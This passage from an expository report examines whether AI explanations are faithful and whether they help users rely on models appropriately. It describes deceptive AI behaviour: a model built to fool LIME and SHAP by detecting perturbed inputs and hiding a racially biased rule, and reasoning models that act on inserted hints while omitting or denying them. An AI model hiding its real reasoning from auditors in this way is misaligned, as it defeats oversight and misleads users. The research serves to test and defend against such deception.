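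A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used this prediction to send patients with asthma home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

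The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, though they couldn't see it. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell which similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but someone could correct that mistake by changing a single number.

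Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and g converts the probability to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one measurement, such as age, affects the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of measurements, and people can view it as a heat map. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any.

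The new model showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team hadn't known about the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule-based system never learned them.

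This detail supports the researchers' caution, since there were other dangerous patterns in the data. But it also shows a limit of readable models, because the team's readable model revealed only part of what a more accurate model could learn from the same patients.

### When past accuracy fails to carry over

The pneumonia predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, but they would have failed once hospitals used them to change that care. The proper test, as a defender of tested records could point out, is whether patients do better when doctors use the model. That test is a clinical trial, and the researchers were still deciding which models were safe enough to try in one. Understanding a model is especially valuable at that stage, because there is no record yet of how patients fare when doctors use it.

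Understanding a model helps less when the model is used in a new place. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Someone who understood such a system might be able to explain the difference, but the hospital would still have to test it on local cases to find out how often it was right. That test would reveal the problem even if nobody understood the system.

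Rare errors are harder to find by testing. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one set of notes out of 1,000, a test on 500 sets has a 61% chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Inspecting the model's internals could in principle reveal the cause before the mistake appears. This is a good reason to develop better tools, but current ones often miss even behaviour that researchers planted, as the auditing experiments showed.

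Jacovi and colleagues list conditions that must hold for a test to support trust. The test data must have correct labels and resemble the cases the user will meet, those cases mustn't change much over time, and the score must measure what the user cares about. Knowing how a model works can help someone notice that one of these conditions fails, as one did for asthma. Noticing this also takes knowledge of the subject, because a reader who knew nothing about medicine might have accepted the asthma rule. For most users, a record of accuracy on the right task is a better basis for trust than understanding how the model works, which is most useful for finding where that record doesn't apply.

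### Trusting a model and trusting one answer

A doctor who knows that 80% of a model's summaries are right may have good reason to use the model, but that figure doesn't help the doctor decide whether to accept the summary on the screen.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time. An explanation then shows that it does better on some kinds of cases than others. The model's overall accuracy hasn't changed, but the user can now predict when it is likely to be right. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

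In the earlier example, the doctor mainly needs to know that the model does badly on rare diseases. A table of test results by disease would be enough. So would a confidence score, if summaries given 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. An explanation of one summary helps only if explanations tend to look different when the summary is wrong. If they are equally convincing either way, the doctor may trust the model more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

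### Relying on experts

Most of the benefit of inspecting a model has to reach users through other people, which is normal. According to research cited by Lee and See, people trust engineers they have never met because they rely on the training and regulation behind the profession. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a basis for warranted trust in a model, but note that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about people, not about AI.

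The user's trust can depend on the model's quality only if the expert's verdict does. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and an inspection catches 22% of the faulty models and never rejects a sound one. That 22% is close to the success rate on the hardest models in the auditing experiments. The expert rejects 22 models and approves 978, of which 78 are faulty. An approved model therefore has about an 8% chance of being faulty, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before inspection. If the inspection caught 90% of the faulty models, the chance would fall to about 1%.

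An inspector should publish how often the inspection method finds known faults, along with the verdict on the model. The verdict covers only the version the inspector examined, so users need a new verdict if the developer fine-tunes the model again.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives different rights to organisations that use AI and to people affected by decisions made with it. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for an organisation such as a bank or hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk systems. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or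 fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article explicitly requires an explanation of the model's internal computation. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, so Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear because its part of the Act had a general start date of 2 August 2026, but the article depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems.

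### Measuring reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that users' reported trust and their reliance were only weakly correlated, so a study needs to measure both. They describe several measures of reliance:

- The agreement rate is the share of all the AI's answers that the user accepts.
- Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts.
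- Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects.
- Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers that the user handles correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

A user may also agree with the AI because they already reached the same answer. To separate this from reliance, some experiments ask users to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the user then changes to the AI's answer.

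Outside experiments, researchers can rarely calculate overreliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. But the records don't show whether the answers were right or whether the user checked them elsewhere.

An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. An AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Users see the answers either with or without explanations, and half of the answers they reject are correct after they rework them.

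| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 96% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 2.5% |
| Appropriate reliance | 82% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 80% |

Without explanations, the final number of correct answers is 76 + ½ × 10 = 81. With explanations, it is 78 + ½ × 4 = 80, the same as if the user had accepted every answer. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would think the explanations had worked. They stopped the user from rejecting two right answers, but they also led the user to accept four more wrong ones.

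Whether the explanations improve accuracy depends on how often users reach a correct answer after rejecting the one they were given. If they do so for a share q of rejected answers, they end up with 76 + 10q correct answers without explanations and 78 + 4q with them, which are equal when q = 1/3. For an expert who gets 90% of the rejected answers right, the explanations lower the total from 85 to 81.6. For a beginner who gets 20% right, they raise it from 78 to 78.8. They also reduce the number of answers the user has to work on from ten to four, which might be worth a small loss of accuracy if mistakes do little harm.

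None of these figures shows whether the trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. To find out, the experimenter would have to repeat the study with a less accurate AI. If only 60 of its answers were right and users still accepted 96, the drop in accuracy would have had no effect on how much they relied on it.

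## Testing whether an explanation matches the model's computation

Before showing explanations to users, developers should check that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the output. Users usually can't check this themselves, and an explanation that would sound just as convincing whatever the model was doing gives them no grounds for trust.

An explanation can be true and still be unfaithful to the model's computation. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is correct, but a model that had memorised the answer could write the same sentence. Asking an expert whether the reasoning sounds right therefore doesn't test faithfulness. A better test is to change something in the model or its input and see what happens to the explanation or the answer.

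### Scrambling the weights

An early warning came from image recognition, where researchers use saliency maps to show which pixels mattered to a model's answer. In the simplest kind, the importance of pixel i is the gradient

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i,

which is how quickly the score S for a label changes as the pixel's value x_i changes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a saliency map describes what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones.

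Gradient maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the team scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model. People find a neat outline of a bird convincing because they expect the model to rely on the bird, but the same outline appears even when the model has been scrambled and can no longer recognize birds.

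*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) accepts the principle but finds the test a poor way to rank methods. It shows that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, since two noise maps have nothing in common. It also argues that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers ignore a lake in the background, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank on both maps. On another test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the high-scoring parts matter most to the model, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

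The result of a scrambling test also depends on the task. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both methods passed. A failure is a reason to investigate further, and a pass means little without other evidence.

### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

Many of the altered inputs on which LIME and SHAP test a model could never occur. For a table of defendants, LIME adds random noise to every column, which can produce a person with 2.4 previous convictions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. Their model has the form

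e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased rule that the company wants to use. In the COMPAS experiment, it labelled defendants high risk if they were African-American and low risk otherwise. The harmless rule, ψ, used a made-up column unrelated to race. The team trained a separate classifier to tell real records from altered ones, and its output determined which rule applied. Real defendants therefore got the biased rule, while the altered records that LIME and SHAP use to query the model mostly got the harmless one.

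Once the biased rule was disguised, LIME ranked a made-up column above race for every test record, and SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84% of them. In one LIME explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight on the made-up column went from 0 to 0.42. The version built to fool LIME still made the same decision as the biased rule on every test record, and the version built to fool SHAP did so on 91%.

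The attack requires someone who wants to deceive, so it doesn't show that an honest developer's scores are wrong. But a regulator can't clear a model of bias based on the scores alone.

Researchers have since developed defences. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's answer on each altered record with its answers on the most similar real ones. If the answers follow different patterns, the model is probably switching rules. They report that this method detected the attack and revealed the hidden columns. Other methods generate more realistic altered records, which are harder for the attacker to detect. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the attack on COMPAS and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the bias better. These defences make the original attack harder, though a company could still look for a better way to hide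 the bias.

### Inserting hints

The usual way to test a model's written reasons for its answer is to introduce something that could influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), adding a misleading cue to the prompt, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The cue often changed the model's answer, and the model then justified the new answer without mentioning the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

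Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This matters to developers who fine-tune with rewards, because the training may teach a shortcut that never appears in the model's written reasons.

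Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another presented it as coming from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the answer as influenced. The score is

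faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose working acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Young scored the 10,276 influenced answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. The second searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three other models. The table gives both rates in percent and the difference in percentage points.

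| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Difference | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | +7.7 | 97.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | +9.8 | 94.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | −9.1 | 71.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | +20.7 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | +20.0 | 94.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | +18.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | +30.6 | 98.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | +12.3 | 75.1 |
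| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | +6.5 | 67.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | +23.3 | 80.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | +10.2 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | −2.6 | 37.1 |

The ranking depends heavily on the scoring method, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh under one and first under the other. For the professor hint, the overall rate is 53.9% when scored by Claude and 97.3% when scored by the word search, probably because the search also counts working that mentions the professor but presents the answer as reached independently. Young didn't check either method against human labels. Under both methods, every model sometimes leaves out the hint.

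The rates also depend on the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed. A developer who tells users that a model's reasons are "75% faithful" would therefore be giving them a number that means little outside that test.

Models acknowledge some influences more often than others. By Claude's scoring, they acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of influenced answers but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Model size explained very little of the difference between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will give more faithful reasons.

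The rates in the table describe the working, which many products hide or shorten. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in the working about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also finds that how far the working and the final answer diverge varies widely between models. Young thinks the models recognise the hint and then suppress it, but they may be leaving it out along with most of the other working, since a final answer is usually short. Either way, someone who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint.

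One of the test's two weaknesses is that some answers may change for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose adding any sentence changes the answer to 6% of questions, and a third of those changes land on the hinted option by chance. That is 2% of all runs. The least susceptible model followed the hints in 20.2% of runs, so about a tenth of its "influenced" answers would have nothing to do with the hint, and leaving the hint out of the explanation would be correct. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would measure this effect, but Young doesn't report such a comparison.

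The other weakness is that working that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in other respects. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. For instance, a hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely, and the model might then choose C for the reasons it gives. Those reasons would be incomplete but partly accurate. Conversely, the working can mention a hint while the rest is made up.

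Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by cutting the steps short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models and found, by Young's account, that the effect varied substantially between tasks.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint experiments show that written reasons can leave something out, but they don't show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared a written explanation with an internal circuit. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

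The traced circuit has two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 59, and gives roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5.

Together, the paths give the answer 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the ten from 6 + 9, because the estimate of 92 already includes it. The last-digit feature was also active when the model calculated citation years and filled in spreadsheet values, so it seems to be a general part of how the model adds.

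The written explanation is partly right, since both methods use 6 + 9 to get the final 5, but the carrying it describes doesn't match the model's computation. Claude wrote the explanation after giving the answer and had presumably been trained on many human descriptions of addition, so there was little reason to expect it to describe its own computation. A model that writes out the working before answering could be different, because it can use the digits it has written.

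The order of steps can also mislead, because the answer may have shaped the working that appears before it. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, describes a maths example in which Claude settled on the number it was supposed to reach and then worked out steps leading to it.

These comparisons assume that the traced circuit is accurate. Tracing is also better at showing that a step exists than that it doesn't, since a diagram might show no carrying only because the tracing missed it.

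### What a circuit diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues traced this circuit in a replacement model, not in Claude itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested how well such replacements imitate the original in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their best replacement for a small 18-layer model often behaved differently from the original, choosing the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

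For an individual prompt, the team corrects this by adding the replacement's errors back. For example, if an MLP block outputs 10 and the replacement outputs 7, the correction is 3. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it would do so however bad the features were, so the match isn't evidence for the diagram. The corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes with no inputs, and each one represents an unexplained part of the computation.

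Simplifying the diagram loses more of the behaviour. The team's usual settings remove about nine tenths of the diagram's nodes and reduce the behaviour it explains by 20%.

The original method also doesn't explain attention. It shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mattered mainly by directing attention. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to trace some of these effects, but many questions about attention remain open, according to the post.

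The best evidence for a circuit comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations. Getting the direction of an effect right is weaker evidence than predicting its size, but much stronger evidence than a diagram that looks sensible. Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

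However, the published examples are successes. Tracing gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, so a developer who showed users a circuit diagram for every answer would show many poor ones. Showing only the good ones could mislead users about how well anyone understands the model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research.

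### Features that change when the SAE is retrained

An explanation may also depend on which SAE the researchers trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with its best one-to-one match in the larger run. A pair counted as the same feature if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 45 degrees).

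The table shows the percentage of features that passed, for two kinds of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | Standard ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

The smaller runs reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the largest one. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same features. In one moderately similar matched pair, a language model described one feature as medical words, especially about cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions and code. An explanation that cited either feature would depend on which SAE the developer used.

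Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data. They cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who varied the random seed instead and found that SAEs trained on the same data also learn substantially different features. So even a developer with plenty of data can't assume that a feature will reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed.

The instability of SAE features may be less serious than it sounds, because two SAEs can use different directions to cover the same part of activation space. Ghosh and colleagues cite a later finding that the unstable features add little to reconstruction and tend to lie in groups whose combined space does reappear across SAEs. If so, claims about a group of features are safer than claims about a single feature.

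How much this matters depends on the use. A system such as SAERL, which ignores feature labels, might work just as well with a different dictionary, but an explanation for users requires a correct label. A developer should at least retrain the SAE with another seed and check that the feature reappears, though a stable feature can still have no effect on the answer.

### A short procedure

A developer can test an explanation before showing it to users by treating it as a prediction:

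1. Write down what should happen if the explanation is right, and what should stay the same. In the addition example, replacing the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "6 and 8" should change the answer from 95 to 94 without changing the estimate of its size.
2. Make the change in the original model, using new prompts that played no part in finding the explanation.
3. Repeat the test with a random direction of the same length, and again with unrelated features that were equally active.
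4. Test a simpler explanation in the same way, such as a single neuron or a probe direction.
5. Report the results for all the prompts, including those where the method found no explanation.

The controls can change the conclusion. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 sums wrong when the developer removes the last-digit features, and 50 wrong when the developer instead removes equally active features unrelated to last digits. Most of the errors in the first test would then come from disturbing the model, rather than from losing the last-digit features. The model is much less likely to produce a specific predicted answer, such as 94, by accident.

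The same procedure works for explanations that don't involve the model's internals. If LIME gives a word the highest score, deleting that word should change the output more than deleting a random one. If a model writes that it flagged a patient's notes because the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the developer can remove warfarin from the notes and see whether the flag disappears. As a control, the developer can remove an unrelated drug instead, since the model might respond to any change in the list of medicines.

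A pass shows that warfarin mattered to the flag, but other factors may have mattered too. The developer also needs to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change the computation without changing the wording of the explanations.

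## Measuring what explanations do to users' reliance

A faithful explanation can still make a user worse at spotting wrong answers, for example by making every answer look carefully worked out. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people an AI's answers with and without explanations and comparing what the people do.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. In the review tasks, some explanations highlighted the words that supported the suggestion. The team used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. With a much better AI, people could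 have done well by accepting every suggestion, and the experiment would have revealed little about their judgement.

In some of the tasks, people and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong.

Persuasion of this kind can look like an improvement. If there are only two options, rejecting a wrong suggestion means choosing the right one, so a user's accuracy is

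a·R + (1 − a)(1 − W),

where a is the share of the AI's suggestions that are right, R is the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and W is the share of wrong ones that the user accepts. Suppose an explanation raises both R and W by d. Accuracy then changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)d.

If the AI is right 80% of the time and explanations make users 10 percentage points more likely to accept both its correct and its incorrect answers, users' accuracy rises by 6 points, although they have become no better at telling the two apart. If the AI is right half of the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right less often than that, their accuracy falls. So a gain in accuracy alone isn't evidence that an explanation improved users' judgement.

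In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues used models simple enough to show in full, which avoided the risk that an explanation of a complicated model fails because it leaves too much out. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, by a fixed amount and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the whole calculation or only the predicted price.

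People who saw how the two-feature model calculated its output were better at predicting that output, but they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as a price that was much too high for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. The researchers think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then paid less attention to how unusual the apartment was.

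This doesn't undermine the case for a readable model in the pneumonia project. The researchers who found the asthma problem were looking for errors and knew that the model's predictions could harm patients. But developers shouldn't expect the same vigilance from someone seeing a model for the first time and working quickly through a list of cases.

### What the pooled studies compare

Single experiments disagree, so several researchers have combined their results. These combined results are easy to confuse because they cover different outcomes. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is about trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines the share of correct decisions in classification tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares the performance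 of people working with AI to that of people or AI alone.

| Analysis | Evidence | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | 90 studies | More or less explainable AI | Trust | Correlation of 0.20 |
| Haag | 4,589 participants | AI with explanations against no AI | Correct decisions | +0.52 |
| Haag | 7,706 participants | AI with explanations against AI without them | Correct decisions | +0.09 |
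| Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments | People with AI against people alone | Task performance | +0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments | People with AI against the better of the two alone | Task performance | −0.23 |

All the results except the correlation are standardised differences, meaning the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If participants' scores typically differ from the average by about 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 6 points and an effect of 0.09 a gain of about 1 point.

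The larger of Haag's two effects, 0.52, includes the benefit of having an AI's answer at all. The other, 0.09, is the relevant figure for a developer who already has a model and is deciding whether to add explanations.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants removed after the experiment began. The average effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, just short of significance.

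The kind of explanation didn't clearly matter either. Haag compared scores for input features, similar examples from the data, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The effects were 0.11, 0.07 and −0.02, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. This is plausible, but the analysis didn't measure fit.

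Persuasion could also account for some of the gain. Most AIs in such experiments are right more often than not, so an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, raises their accuracy. Haag measured only the share of correct decisions, so the analysis can't separate persuasion from better judgement. It also couldn't test whether the effect depends on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported that accuracy or it varied too little between them.

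The result of −0.23 comes from a harder comparison than the positive numbers, so it doesn't conflict with them. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the person with the AI's help 85%. The AI has helped the person, but accepting all its answers would have been better. Vaccaro and colleagues found such losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content, such as text, tended to show gains. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. These results give developers a reason to compare the assisted user with the model alone as well as with the unassisted user.

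### Why more trust isn't better trust

Atf and Lewis report a correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call it moderate in their summary and weak in their results, and by the scale they use, it is weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20² = 0.04).

A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because an explanation that accurately reveals a bad model should lower people's trust in it. Suppose users meet one system that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 50% of the time, and initially expect both to be right 70% of the time. One kind of explanation raises their expectation to 80% for both systems. Another raises it to 90% for the good system and lowers it to 50% for the bad one. The second kind makes trust match each system's accuracy, but a study that measured only the average change in trust would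 find that it had no effect.

None of the three analyses applies Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether users' trust follows changes in the quality of the AI.

In many studies, trust also comes from things that have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and calculations, but this had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a company that wanted to make money. This may have been a reasonable ground for trust, but a more detailed explanation of the calculations wouldn't have strengthened it.

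Studies that ask people to rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it have a further problem, because people who like a system may rate it highly on everything. Randomly assigning people to a version with or without explanations avoids this, but still measures only an attitude. Given earlier evidence that attitudes and reliance are only weakly related, even a clear rise in trust would not show what people do when the system gives a wrong answer.

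### Explanations from language models

Most of the pooled studies tested classifiers. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations might be more persuasive than a list of feature scores.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Links to sources and inconsistencies in the explanation each reduced reliance on wrong answers. For example, a model might answer that one river is longer than another and then give lengths that imply the opposite. A reader needs neither knowledge of rivers nor trust in the model to notice the inconsistency and have a reason to doubt the answer.

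General-knowledge questions make it hard to isolate the effect of an explanation, because some people already know the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) therefore used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school, assuming they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

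Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1 and said whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The team randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw

- only the answer,
- the answer and the model's full working,
- the answer and a summary of the working,
- the answer and an argument that it was right, or
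- the answer and arguments both for and against it.

A different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. For the one-sided version, this model was prompted to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows what the team calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
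|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Full working | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the working | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, people couldn't improve their accuracy by indiscriminately accepting more of them. This makes the experiment a better test of judgement than one in which the AI is usually right.

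Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's working and the one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments improve judgement. Their table doesn't support this very well. People who saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust. The full working made people accept many more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw a summary did better on both kinds of answer than people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument comes closest to the pattern the team describes. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

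People shown two-sided arguments accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2% for those shown the answer alone. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, and slightly more if some people are generally more trusting than others. The larger increases in acceptance of right answers are roughly twice their standard errors. The experiment gives some reason to try showing both sides, but it is too small to establish that this works.

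People who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 56.7% with two-sided arguments, and 58.9% with the full working. The full working also produced the lowest rate of false trust in this group. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided arguments, at 64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. They may have known enough to tell a serious objection from a weak one. In one example, the AI had correctly evaluated an integral, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as mishandling a substitution, rather than mistakes in the solution.

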